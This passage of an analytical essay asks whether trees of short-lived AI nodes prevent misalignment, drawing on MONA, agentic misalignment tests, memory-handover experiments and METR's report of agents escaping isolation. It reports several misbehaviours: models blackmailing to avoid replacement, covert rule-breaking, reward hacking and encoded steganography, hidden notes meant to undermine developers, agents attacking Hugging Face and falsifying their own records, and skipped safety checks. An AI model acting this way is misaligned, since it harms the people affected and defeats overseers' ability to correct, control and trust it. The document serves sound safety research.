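where r_i is the reward at step i and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later rewards. An early action can therefore earn credit for making a later reward easier to get. MONA replaces the sum with

r_i(immediate) + r_i(approval)

The approval is an overseer's judgement, made without seeing what the action leads to, of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The model can still carry out long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer in advance. A model trained with MONA has no training incentive to prepare a hack whose reward arrives at a later step, even if the overseer would never detect the hack.

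In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved programming problems in two steps, much like the model in Barak and Edelman's example. It first wrote ten tests and received a reward for making them valid and correct. It then wrote code and received a reward for passing its own tests. Under ordinary RL, it learned to write trivial tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. MONA used the same rewards but did not use the second reward to train the first step. Models trained with MONA scored lower on their own tests than models trained with ordinary RL, but higher on a held-out set of good tests.

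In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. In the data, the correct answer was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, while the applicant's finances pointed to the correct answer only 70% of the time. A second model penalised any reference to nationality. With ordinary RL, the model almost never triggered the penalty but still scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality. It had learned to hide the information in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English. With MONA, the model reached about the best score possible without knowing the nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not change its decisions.

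In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues once reversed the penalty by mistake, so that the model earned extra reward for mentioning nationality. It still hid the information in its tone. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before their training began, and that this shaped what it then learned.

The third environment was a simple grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. The agent could score twice by blocking the camera with a box. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the figures from the original researchers' released data and adds small experiments in which a trained classifier replaced the perfect overseer.

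| Training method | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Each run could last up to 50 steps under either method, so the improvement came from the reward, not from a shorter lifetime. The zero in the last row is less encouraging than it looks, because an agent that mostly fails at the task has little chance to cheat at it. Heath trained his agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and he attributes the poor result to too little training.

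The protection also requires that approval not depend on outcomes. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model then made. The model learned to steer that copy through the tone of the summary, and the hack returned.

### What MONA leaves untouched

MONA does not address misbehaviour that earns reward within a single step. A chatbot, for example, can flatter a user to get a good rating in one reply. In the programming task, a model could write code that recognised each test input and printed the expected answer. David Lindner, one of the paper's authors, told the interviewer Daniel Filan that this sometimes happened, and that the researchers discouraged it by penalising long programs. He argued that single-step hacks are easier to detect and fix because the model has fewer ways to mislead an overseer in one step than in ten.

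The length of a step therefore matters as much as the length of the incentive. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to keep each step well short of one in which the model could do unacceptable harm, and they warn that this may severely constrain a highly capable model. If an overseer scores a node only on its finished answer, the node's whole ten-minute run is one step, and MONA doesn't protect against anything the node does during it.

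Filan questioned how far the programming result would generalise. If the grader had scored tests only on correctness, easy tests would have scored as well as thorough ones, and MONA would have given the model no reason to avoid them. Lindner agreed that the grader's slight preference for thorough tests probably explained the result. He considered this preference realistic, because a human overseer would also find it odd if a model kept writing the same trivial test. The method seems to need an overseer who is at least mildly suspicious of the behaviour it is meant to prevent.

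MONA makes it less likely that a node's training has taught it to scheme across steps, but it offers no guarantee against goals that the reward did not create. Lindner confirmed to Filan that the method addresses behaviour that training rewards, not a model that starts out with a bad goal and merely behaves well. The MONA paper adds that if developers succeed in giving a model a "character", the model may pursue hacks that its RL training never encouraged. The approval signal might also instil a long-term goal, since it rewards the model for steps that look good for the distant future. Carlsmith thinks short episodes could teach long-term aims in this way.

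### Misconduct within one short context

Some recent tests show that a model can act on the goals it starts with in very little time. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave sixteen models control of email at a fictional company and instructed each to advance American industrial competitiveness. Each model learned from the emails that the company was changing direction, that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon with a model that shared his aims, and that the executive was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail in 96 of 100 runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta each in 80, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79. Telling the models not to use employees' personal affairs as leverage reduced blackmail but did not eliminate it.

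No model had to develop a goal over a long run. In this version of the test, the instructions supplied the goal, and the emails supplied both the threat and the means to resist it. The model brought a readiness to use blackmail. Some models also used blackmail when the company's aims matched their own and replacement was the only threat, so an assigned goal wasn't essential. A single node might do all the reading and writing this involved.

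The strongest reason for doubt is that the scenario was artificial. It placed an affair, a deadline and a threat in a few emails and left the model few other ways to protect itself, which may have prompted it to continue a familiar kind of story. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. This suggests that the model was not just playing along with an obvious test, but a model's stated belief may not drive its behaviour. The rates also come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so they are not estimates for current systems.

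Schoen and colleagues (2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested a broader range of situations and found lower rates. They looked for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or lying about having done so. OpenAI's o3 acted covertly in 13% of cases and o4-mini in 8.7%. After training against this behaviour, the rates fell to 0.4% and 0.3%. Developers can therefore change the tendencies a model has when it starts a task without changing how long it runs. However, part of the fall may have occurred because the models got better at recognising tests. The trained models mentioned more often that they might be under evaluation, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions.

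There is also some dispute about what such tests should count as misconduct. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) points out that two of Schoen and colleagues' scenarios test whether a model will secretly report evidence of a crime to the authorities, but don't specify what the model should do. Its own tests reverse the usual conflict by setting the company's interests against the law, so a model fails by being too loyal to the company. A node with no private goal could fail this way if it helped the author of its instructions hide a fraud.

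Misconduct can also be much less dramatic than blackmail. In one scenario from *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026), a user dictates an email and tells an agent to send it exactly as written. The agent commits misconduct if it instead sends a softened version, which the recipient would take to be the user's own words. A preference for tact acquired in training could lead an agent to do this in a single action, with no concern for the distant future. The researchers designed the situations to resemble ordinary use and discarded any run in which the agent's private notes mentioned a possible test. They call this precaution "conservative rather than foolproof" because a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

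## Goals passed from one short-lived node to the next

An agent can send a softened email within a single run, but a node with a project that takes months would need later nodes to continue it. A tree can only do long tasks if its nodes can continue each other's work, and whatever lets them continue honest work may also let them continue other projects.

### A thousand hours in ten-minute pieces

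The usual method is a relay, in which each node continues from the previous node's notes. Supporters of HCH use this relay to argue that a tree of short-lived people can imitate one person who thinks for a very long time. If so, it can also imitate a team of such people, or a whole company.

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* calls the same construction iteration. For a task x and three workers H, who get 15 minutes each, it has the form

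f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

The first, innermost worker receives the task, the number of calls still to come (two) and an empty starting note. The second worker receives the first one's partial answer, and the third completes it. The page describes this as much more powerful than a single worker, if people can write and read the notes in the time they have. Ought's researchers later tried relays with real people.

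A thousand hours of thought is 60,000 minutes, or 6,000 nodes at ten minutes each. But if each node spends two minutes reading the note from the previous node and two minutes updating it, only six minutes remain for the question, and the job takes 10,000 nodes. The nodes have to work one after another, because each needs the previous node's note, so the job takes about 69 days of continuous running.

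Capping the number of levels doesn't prevent this. A tree with five levels and ten questions per node has 10,000 nodes on its bottom level. The first can return the note as its answer, its parent can include it in the question to the second, and so on through all 10,000.

One argument for short lifetimes was that ten minutes allows only about 120 five-second thoughts in a row. With six minutes for thinking, each node in the relay has time for 72. The whole relay has time for 720,000, and each thought can build on whatever the note has preserved.

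The relay restores long thought by passing written work from one node to the next, and it can pass on a goal in the same way. The fortieth node might decide that one of two pension schemes must win and record this in the note as a settled conclusion. The remaining 9,960 nodes would then start from that conclusion, and none would need to run for more than ten minutes.

### A fixed worker and a note

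A simple model shows what can pass along the chain. Let F stand for everything that is the same at the start of each run, such as the worker's knowledge, character and standing instructions. Let m_i be the note that node i receives, which has room for at most B bits. Each node turns one note into the next:

m_(i+1) = F(m_i)

Earlier events affect later nodes only through the note, so later nodes can't distinguish two histories that leave the same note. A note of B bits can take at most 2^B values. With B = 1, it can hold only a yes or no, which leaves almost no room for a new goal but also no room for a proof.

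A 500-word note has about 3,000 characters, or 24,000 bits at eight bits per character. Picking out one of a thousand goals that the worker already understands takes only ten bits, and stating a new goal in a sentence takes perhaps 500. The details of the work, such as measurements and failed attempts, take much more. Repeatedly shortening the note will therefore usually damage the work long before it keeps the goals out.

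A handover loses whatever the node didn't put into words. Ought acknowledges that passing a task to a new worker destroys the old worker's internal state, but considers this probably acceptable if workers can leave notes. The losses include hunches, a feel for which approach is promising, and any goal that rests on a mood or taste the worker couldn't describe, but a goal that fits in one sentence can survive.

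Written goals may also fade. If each handover has a 1% chance of dropping a given sentence, half of such sentences will be gone after 69 handovers, or less than twelve hours of work. A sentence would have an even chance of lasting through 10,000 nodes only if the risk were about one in 14,400 per handover. The tree's question also has to last through every handover, but software can copy it into each note unchanged. The conclusions reached so far are harder to protect because nodes must be free to revise them, yet the relay is useless if they fade. A goal that looks like one of those conclusions can last as long as they do.

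A written goal also needs a node that will act on it, and F determines how a node responds to the note. A corrigible node that reads "make sure the first scheme wins" may check who wanted this. It is more likely to comply if the line looks like an instruction from the people in charge, or if the note gives persuasive reasons. If every node already has the goal when it starts, the note only needs to record progress towards it.

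### How a handover can lengthen a goal

Handovers can also create lasting goals that nobody had before. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had five Claude models do small programming chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file, and write notes for later sessions. In some sessions, the user asked the model to prioritise speed "here". Depending on the model, between 77% and 99% of the notes recorded speed as a standing goal, and only 32 of 575 limited it to that task. In other sessions, the user told the model to stop asking for confirmation. On a five-level scale of how much a permission covers, 93% of the 599 notes recorded a broader permission than the user had given, by two levels on average.

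Liang and colleagues describe the change with two versions of a note:

(act, c₀) and (act, ·)

The first note records what to do and the context, c₀, in which it was right. The second note has lost the context. Suppose that acting without checking is safe in c₀ and harmful everywhere else. A worker who follows the first note exactly never does harm. If a fifth of later tasks share the context c₀, a worker who follows the second note does harm in the other 80%.

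In a tree, short node lifetimes could therefore help long-term goals form, though they are meant to prevent them. A worker who stays with a job for a year may remember that a request for speed applied to only one chore, but a worker who has ten minutes must write the request down for the next worker and can easily leave out that limit. The note can then extend the request's goal horizon from one task to an indefinite number.

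Another experiment was close to a real relay. Each model maintained a note over ten sessions of legitimate repairs, in which the program was correct and an outdated test needed updating. Nothing in these sessions asked for or rewarded cheating. The researchers then gave the models a benchmark on which they could pass the tests only by violating the specification. Claude Opus 4.8 cheated in 29% of runs without the note and 74% with it, while the note barely affected Claude Fable 5.

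### What each channel carries

A designer can reduce these losses, or the spread of goals, by choosing what one node may pass to another.

| Channel | What a later node receives | Where it can go |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | The reply to one question | To the parent, who may pass it on |
| Full transcript | Everything the earlier node wrote | To a successor, while it fits in the local context |
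| Pointer | A reference that the node may open | Through nodes that never open it |
| Follow-up message | A new question, plus the workspace of the node consulted earlier | To any node for which the sender holds a reference |
| Shared files or writable memory | Whatever earlier nodes wrote and nobody removed | To every node with access, including nodes in later trees |

A full transcript keeps context that a summary may lose, but people can't run a long relay on transcripts. If each node leaves 1,500 words of thinking aloud, the third would need twelve minutes to read the 3,000 words from the first two, at 250 words a minute. Models read faster, but at 2,000 tokens per node, a million-token local context fills up after 500 nodes, or about 83 hours of the relay.

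Transcripts do not fully prevent goals from spreading either. Liang and colleagues gave models memories of the harmless chores, then set them simulated tasks with much higher stakes, where acting without a check would do serious damage. With no memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped the check in fewer than 1% of runs. With the raw transcript, they skipped it in 10% to 60% of runs, depending on the model and the type of task, and with their own notes, in 35% to 81%. The transcripts contained exactly what the user had said, so the models must have inferred a broader rule. The researchers chose tasks where the old instruction didn't apply and loaded the memory every time, so the rates are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use.

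A node can pass on a pointer without opening the document it refers to, so a goal written in that document could pass through many nodes that might have rejected it if they had read it.

Strong HCH lets nodes send direct messages and share memory, which makes it harder to contain goals passed between them. In a tree that passes only questions and answers, a parent who notices a strange goal in one answer can leave it out of the next question. With shared memory, a node can pass something to a node in a distant branch without their common ancestor seeing it. Ought prefers data that nodes cannot alter in place, partly because each worker can then follow the simple rule of returning whatever is most helpful to the one who asked. What a worker should do is less clear when a change can affect distant parts of the tree without going through the parent.

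Strong HCH also lets a node send follow-up questions to a node it has already consulted. Nobody can save a person's state of mind and restart it, so Ought would have a new worker take over the old one's workspace and continue the conversation. The taxonomy also describes workspaces that stay open after they have sent an answer, so that successive workers can improve it. Each worker still has only 15 minutes, but the workspace has no fixed end. Even a tree that passes only answers can pass information to later trees if its software saves those answers and reuses them when the same question comes up again.

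### Whether anyone reads the notes

The main reply in favour of short lifetimes is that a goal formed in a ten-minute node can outlast the node only if it appears in text that somebody can check. A person who thinks alone for a thousand hours can keep an intention private the whole time.

Checking that text can take much less time than the work itself. In the relay of 10,000 nodes, notes of 500 words come to five million words, which take a person about 333 hours to read. If each node changes only 80 words, which someone typing 40 words a minute can write in two minutes, the changes come to 800,000 words and take 53 hours to read, about a twentieth of the thousand hours of thought that went into the work.

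The advantage is smaller for language models, because a long-running model usually writes out much of its reasoning as text anyway. It disappears for goals that every node starts with, because those goals don't have to be in the notes. Text can also carry content that an inspector doesn't notice, so a clean inspection doesn't prove that a note is harmless.

Even openly stated notes can be hard to judge. A note that the user dislikes requests for confirmation looks routine. Liang and colleagues rated how broadly each note was worded, but the ratings did not consistently predict how often models acted unsafely when given it. They concluded that checking the text alone is not enough. An inspector would also have to test what a node does after reading the note.

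Ought raises a related worry that every worker may act sensibly on what they can see while the tree as a whole goes wrong, because no one sees all of it. It suggests letting workers call up the entire tree as data and ask sub-questions about it. But this may be circular, because if short-lived workers can't yet solve complex problems piece by piece, they may not be able to inspect a complex computation that way either.

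In practice, people may not check the notes agents pass on at all. *MemoSync* (2026) reports interviews with developers who use coding agents, which often keep instructions and notes in files between sessions. None of the developers had continuously maintained an agent's memory, and outdated entries kept affecting what the agents did. Twelve of them said they couldn't see which entry an agent was following as it worked.

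### Agents that left messages for other agents

*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* provides the most direct test of whether a goal can pass between short-lived agents. The researchers gave one agent a harmful or unwanted goal that it could not achieve in its own session, then checked whether a later agent, whose instructions did not include the goal, carried it out after inheriting the first agent's notes. This happened in 58% of runs when the first agent's instructions stated the goal, and in 18% when they described only what the agent cared about. It never happened in control runs without the goal. Each session was limited to 16,000 output tokens, which a model writing 100 tokens per second would produce in less than three minutes, so a ten-minute limit would not have prevented these handovers.

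Some goals lasted through 100 sessions of unrelated work. In one comparison, goals got through in 71% of runs with no defence, 34% when a language model checked the notes, and 11% when the memory tool was removed. The last figure wasn't zero because the agents could still leave files. All of these goals came from the researchers' prompts, since current models do not generally pursue such goals. The experiment therefore shows that goals can pass through notes, but not how often a model would form one unprompted.

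There is weaker evidence that a model may try this when its prompt says less about how to proceed. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes tests of the model, includes Apollo Research's findings on an early version. Apollo found cases of the model leaving hidden notes to future instances of itself in an effort to undermine its developers' intentions. It recommended against releasing that version, but judged that the attempts would probably not have worked.

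Anthropic attributed the results largely, but not entirely, to a flaw that made the early version too willing to follow harmful instructions. Most of the tests told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost", and none used a typical prompt for a helpful assistant. Anthropic had no results from the same tests for the released version, but based on similar scenarios, it believed that version behaved about as well as other deployed models.

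A much larger case occurred outside any test of notes or memory. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a July 2026 evaluation in which OpenAI meant to isolate every agent. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had received unintentionally impossible tasks and were looking for ways to cheat the scoring.

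Many of these agents ran for several days, and their transcripts often contained many millions of tokens, as much text as thousands of 2,000-token nodes. So the case can't show what ten-minute nodes would do. It also doesn't show a new goal spreading by message from a single source, because many of the agents already wanted to pass an impossible task. In the note model, much of the goal was already in F, and the messages mainly carried progress and plans.

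Some of what METR found is still relevant to handovers. One agent passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger remaining budget, and the newcomer went on to coordinate hundreds of agents. Some conventions also outlived the agents that introduced them, when a later group rediscovered the messages and adopted the same practices. OpenAI told METR that it had wiped an earlier collection of messages on 6 July, but by 8 July newly launched agents were communicating again.

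The case also weakens the argument that an agent near its end has no reason to work toward results it won't see. Several agents that had almost used up their budgets set up experiments to help the others, expecting no benefit themselves because the results would arrive only after these agents had stopped running. One agent abandoned such a plan because it might endanger its own task. According to METR, a researcher suggested that training to collaborate with other agents could explain some of the behaviour, which would mean that the agents had this tendency before they read any message.

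Investigators could read the messages afterwards, which is consistent with the inspection argument, but doing so took three people six days at OpenAI and about $400,000 worth of computing credits, and they relied heavily on AI systems that made errors. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions, though all the cases METR found were small trials. The messages were often hard to understand without extensive context, but the agents that received them seemed to understand them immediately.

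## Goals pursued by the tree as a whole

Even if no node holds a harmful goal or passes one on, a tree can work towards an outcome that is not the goal of any node. Someone who inspected the nodes one at a time would find nothing wrong, and shortening their lifetimes would not remove the tree's goal, because no single node has it.

### Harmless steps that add up

In Christiano's example, the question of what the tree should do for its user is split into two. One node is asked "What does the user want?" and returns a description of the user's values. Another is asked "What behaviour is best according to those values?" Honest nodes can answer both, but together the questions make the tree search for whatever behaviour scores highest on a description that is bound to be incomplete. The user's objections affect the result only if the description includes them.

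Suppose a man of 45 asks a tree to look after his savings. One node reads his messages and reports that he wants the highest possible income at 70. A second works out which investments would provide it. A third considers what could reduce that income and correctly names early withdrawals. A fourth considers how to prevent them and suggests a trust that nobody can open for 25 years. Each node has answered its question well, and none wanted to control him. Yet the tree has produced a plan that stops him from using his savings for 25 years even if he changes his mind, and he may want to help his daughter buy a house when he is 50.

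The danger grows with the size of the search. Suppose one plan in 100,000 exploits a gap in the description, so that it outscores every good plan although the user would hate it. If the tree considers n plans at random, the chance of meeting at least one like this is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^n

The chance is 0.01% with ten plans and 99.995% with a million, and the tree then chooses a bad plan because it ranks first. A tree of a billion nodes could easily consider a million plans.

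Christiano proposed changing the second question to something like "Given that this is my best guess about the user's values, what should I do?" A node can answer this by suggesting that somebody ask the user. The original question gives a node no reason to do so, because it makes the description the standard of success, and learning that the description is wrong doesn't help anyone meet that standard. Nodes would also have to watch for and reject steps that keep the user from interfering. Christiano thought a whole tree could probably work this way, but he wasn't sure, and he said he didn't know exactly what a node should do to remain corrigible. He also expected such a tree to need more nodes to perform equally well.

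A tree can go wrong even if it understands the user correctly. In an example from *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, the operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of agents proposes increasing the number of views, which is a sensible sub-goal. Another group pursues it without understanding how it relates to revenue, and triple-counts the views, which raises the count but not the revenue. An agent that knew the purpose would see that triple-counting was useless. Zhu writes that it remains an open question how to combine aligned agents to make them more capable without introducing this kind of behaviour.

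### Selection among patterns

Christiano's other worry was selection. Nodes read what other nodes have written and choose what to keep, so anything they keep more often becomes more common, even if nobody intends it. This could be an argument, a phrase or a way of splitting up questions. Suppose nodes keep confident answers 60% of the time and cautious ones 50% of the time, because the confident ones look better. If the two start out equally common, confident answers outnumber cautious ones by about six to one after ten rounds ((0.6/0.5)^10 ≈ 6.2), and the tree as a whole has become overconfident.

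Short lifetimes give selection more opportunities, because every handover is another round of selection. Ten-minute nodes need about 48 times as many handovers as eight-hour nodes to do the same amount of thinking. Each ten-minute node also has less time to investigate why the same argument keeps recurring.

Christiano feared that some of these patterns could become powerful and start steering towards outcomes in ways that resist correction. Distillation could then build them into the next model. He thought designers could probably solve this by combining nodes into groups that are more reliable and harder to corrupt than their members, but he admitted they lacked the tools to analyse the problem.

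Ideas can spread between short-lived agents, at least when researchers select them for it. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) used an evolutionary procedure to find ideas that language models would pass on. Some spread along a chain of agents that met briefly and lost their context between sessions. Harmful ideas spread less well than benign ones, and a brief warning in the agents' instructions protected them almost completely. Agents without a task were more susceptible, which is mildly reassuring about trees, where every node has a question to answer. The researchers judged the risk real but currently limited. Because they selected the ideas deliberately, the experiment doesn't show how often such an idea would arise in a tree doing honest work.

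Trends in a population of agents can arise without selection. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, in which models played a donation game over ten generations. The better-performing half survived each generation and advised the newcomers. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but decreased among those built on GPT-4o. Selection could have caused these trends, but so could a tendency to rewrite strategies in one direction. The newer study adds a condition without selection to separate the two explanations. The distinction matters less for a tree, since a consistent bias in how nodes rewrite text could also push the whole tree in a direction that no node chose.

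Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, simulated agents that own farms and divide their output between humans and their own expansion. Agents that gave more to humans expanded more slowly, so selfish agents replaced them, and simple altruism soon disappeared. Altruism lasted longer when agents refused to trade with selfish partners, and longest when they enforced this rule only while enough others did the same. Nodes in a tree don't own farms or multiply, so the result applies to them only by analogy, with ideas in place of agents. Chassang suggests that ideas, rather than copies of agents, spread this way during the Hugging Face attack. That suggestion is speculative, because many of those agents already had the same aim.

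Agents may also change their answers to agree with others. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina et al., 2026) reports that conformity can drive populations of individually aligned agents into stable misaligned states. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) finds that interaction can overturn the preferences of individual models, and that the effects change nonlinearly as the group grows. A successful test with ten nodes may therefore reveal little about a tree of ten thousand. However, a tree that passes only questions and answers should be less exposed to conformity, because its nodes rarely see their neighbours' views. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cautions that studies of collective misalignment define alignment in different ways, and that none of those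 it discusses shows that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

Yudkowsky's objection in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* applies even to a tree with no flawed questions and no selection. It borrows from the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules that turn Chinese questions into Chinese answers. Yudkowsky holds that the system as a whole can understand Chinese even though the man doesn't. But the man can't use the system to order the food he likes, because he doesn't know what the symbols mean.

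Christiano described to Yudkowsky a tree of people who live for a single day and pass around one another's phone numbers, none of whom has any idea of the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy" and thought Christiano found the term amusing but perhaps not inappropriate.

The argument is that people can apply their good intentions only to what they understand. If a tree works out something that none of its nodes understands, such as an advanced mathematical method that nobody could learn in a day, then no node can tell whether the tree is using it for good or evil. Similarly, a computer program can do harm even if kind people carry it out by hand. Yudkowsky adds that letting these people break the rules when they saw fit wouldn't help, because they wouldn't know when to.

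Christiano replied that he had never argued that "a system made of aligned neurons is aligned". In his view, misalignment results from particular optimisation pressures, not simply from combining parts. His plan is to build weak agents that do no harmful optimisation internally, combine them in ways that add capability but not harmful optimisation, and repeat. If every step succeeds, nothing in the tree pushes towards a bad outcome, even if no node has access to the whole tree.

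Yudkowsky imagined a tree with so many nodes that it was in effect running a clever search for whatever its own nodes would approve of, and he expected such a search to find ways to fool them. Christiano conceded that well-meaning nodes can carry out harmful optimisation, and that in this case "we're back to square one". He thought the dispute was about whether people can break up thinking without using such searches, and he hoped experiments would settle it.

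In the comments, a critic accused Christiano of deluding himself that he had removed the pressure towards misalignment. He answered that removing it was his goal, and named three pressures he was still struggling with. People may deliberately optimise in ways they can't align, to stay competitive. Selection may act on the ideas that pass between them. And the people the nodes imitate may sometimes pursue harmful ends, at random or in certain situations.

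Christiano's reply is a sound answer to the claim that misalignment is inevitable, but it requires more than good intentions from nodes. They must recognise a harmful kind of search before they start it, even when each step looks reasonable. Christiano thought a sufficiently paranoid person might conceivably manage this today, but he mainly hoped that better theory would make it possible. He also discussed a tree that adopts a theory purely because it predicts well. The theory might contain an optimiser with its own aims, so nodes would have to inspect how it works. Christiano thought they could do this if they could divide the inspection into small parts, but dividing it risks the same circularity as Ought's idea of having workers inspect the whole tree.

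Another commenter, Eli, pointed out that companies achieve things no single employee could, and that their behaviour is usually only moderately misaligned. He credited this partly to executives who have a fairly good idea of the whole picture. The comparison is somewhat reassuring, but executives build up that picture over years, whereas the node at the top of a tree has the same ten minutes as every other node and knows only what its questions and their answers contain.

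### What a narrow view hides

Researchers have tested whether dividing up work makes models less likely to notice that it serves a bad end. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single models with teams of copies of the same model on 12 tasks. Each task set a business goal against ethics, which the researchers measured mostly by the published principles that Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow. On average, teams of Claude Opus 4.1 did better on the business goal and worse on ethics than the model working alone.

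In one task, a bank wanted to make more profit from consumer loans. Shen and colleagues report that the single model identified the most profitable approach as predatory lending and proposed programmes to improve customers' finances instead. The team proposed finding customers in poor areas, offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing, and minimising attention from regulators.

Another task resembled the example of YouTube views. The models had to build a system that recommended the 50 news articles with the most views, using data in which false articles tended to get more views. In 30 of 50 runs, the single model added safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines. In 37 of 50 runs, teams relied on a language model's predictions, almost always without explicit safeguards. In one run, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to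 approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced method, but approved the strategy without mentioning the difference.

The transcripts suggest why. In the business tasks, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections or web searches, did their part without considering them. Some agents ignored emails from objectors, then left the objectors out of later messages. A manager who splits up a task can easily leave out a constraint on the whole task, and then there may be no other agent responsible for it.

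Single models refused the task more often, and refusals earned perfect ethics scores, but Shen and colleagues attribute only about 22% of the difference to this. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also judged the teams' proposals less ethical. With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, the difference was much smaller on most tasks. The table shows how far the team's ethics score fell below the single model's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

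| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business proposals (ten tasks) | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |
| Treatment of suspected sepsis | 0.154 | 0.007 |

Better training can therefore remove most of the problem in some tasks and none of it in others. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 showed no general difference between working alone and working in a team, partly because its ethics scores were low in both cases. The researchers didn't vary how long the agents ran, so the study is evidence about narrow views and only indirectly about short lifetimes.

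A node with little time can read only a small part of what the tree writes. If each node in a tree of 10,000 writes a 100-word answer, the tree produces a million words. A person who did nothing but read, at 250 words a minute, would get through 2,500 words in ten minutes, or 0.25% of the total. In an eight-hour day they could read 12%.

One commenter on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* suspected that safety depends on a threshold in how long each person works, somewhere between ten minutes and a week. Scientists with a week each could learn what others had discovered and build on it, but with ten minutes each they could not, so the knowledge would be spread across "human transistors" in a machine that none of them understood. Christiano asked what kind of thinking people could not divide up this way. But even if the tree thinks just as well, the commenter's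 safety worry remains, because a person who holds one fragment of a plan may be unable to tell what the plan is for.

A designer could give each node more context, with little extra reading, by sending it the chain of questions that led to its own. At 30 words a question, the nine questions above a node on the tenth level come to 270 words, or about 65 seconds of reading. The agents counting video views would then see that the operator wanted revenue, and the node that suggested a locked trust would see that the savings belonged to the man it was locking out. The chain would not show what other branches were doing, so a node could still miss a harm that arose only when a parent combined its answer with theirs.

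Sharing the larger question with nodes also conflicts with another safety measure. Christiano hoped to protect nodes from corrupting inputs by giving them only simple sub-questions, from which they could not easily guess the larger question. Hiding the larger question can also help a malicious user, because a node may see too little of it to object. People have already obtained harmful help from safe models by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces.

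## Manipulation that takes only minutes

Manipulation changes what a node believes or wants, whereas splitting a harmful request into innocent pieces relies on nodes not noticing what they are helping with. According to the safety claim, no node can manipulate another within ten minutes. But success depends on how long the target takes to read a message and how long the manipulator had to prepare it, and a node's lifetime limits these two times very unequally.

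### Who can manipulate whom

A child node can manipulate its parent through its answer. A person who types 40 words a minute can write a 200-word answer in five minutes, and a parent who reads 250 words a minute can read it in 48 seconds, so ten-minute nodes have time for both. A model that generates 100 tokens per second can write an answer that long in about three seconds.

A parent node can manipulate a child through the question it asks, and a single sentence may be enough because the child knows little else about the case. For example, a parent that favors the first of two pension schemes can ask "What would members lose if the first scheme closed?" without mentioning the second. The child answers honestly, and the parent can then quote the answer as independent support for the first scheme.

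An outsider can reach a node through the top-level question or a document that the node opens. Node lifetime doesn't limit the outsider. A fraudster can spend a year on a prospectus and test it on hundreds of readers, while the node has ten minutes to recognize the fraud. Shortening the node's lifetime to five minutes would only make the fraud harder to detect.

In *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), Stuart Armstrong imagines an ageing billionaire who asks his valet for the family photo albums before dividing his money among his grandnephews. The billionaire won't have time to go through them all, so the valet can influence the will without arguing or faking anything, just by choosing which photos to put on top. A parent with ten minutes to read a stack of answers is in a similar position to the billionaire.

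Christiano replied that the user could ask an AI what it was trying to achieve in the conversation. If it admitted that it was trying to change the user's beliefs, the user could tell it to stop. If it lied, it would have to keep its story consistent under further questions, and Christiano thought tests could expose the lie. Armstrong answered that truthful replies can also mislead. For example, a manipulative valet could say he was helping the billionaire write his will.

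In a tree of short-lived nodes, it is harder for a parent to question a child's answer. Questioning uses up the parent's few minutes, and the child that wrote the answer has already ended, so a new worker has to reply from the written record. The new worker may have no reason to defend a deception, though, unless it started with the same goal as the child.

### How far ten minutes of text moves people

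Several experiments have measured how much a short conversation changes people's minds. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, a model now several generations old. The model was given each person's reasons for the belief and instructed to argue against it. The conversations lasted three rounds and averaged 8.4 minutes, according to the manuscript. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later.

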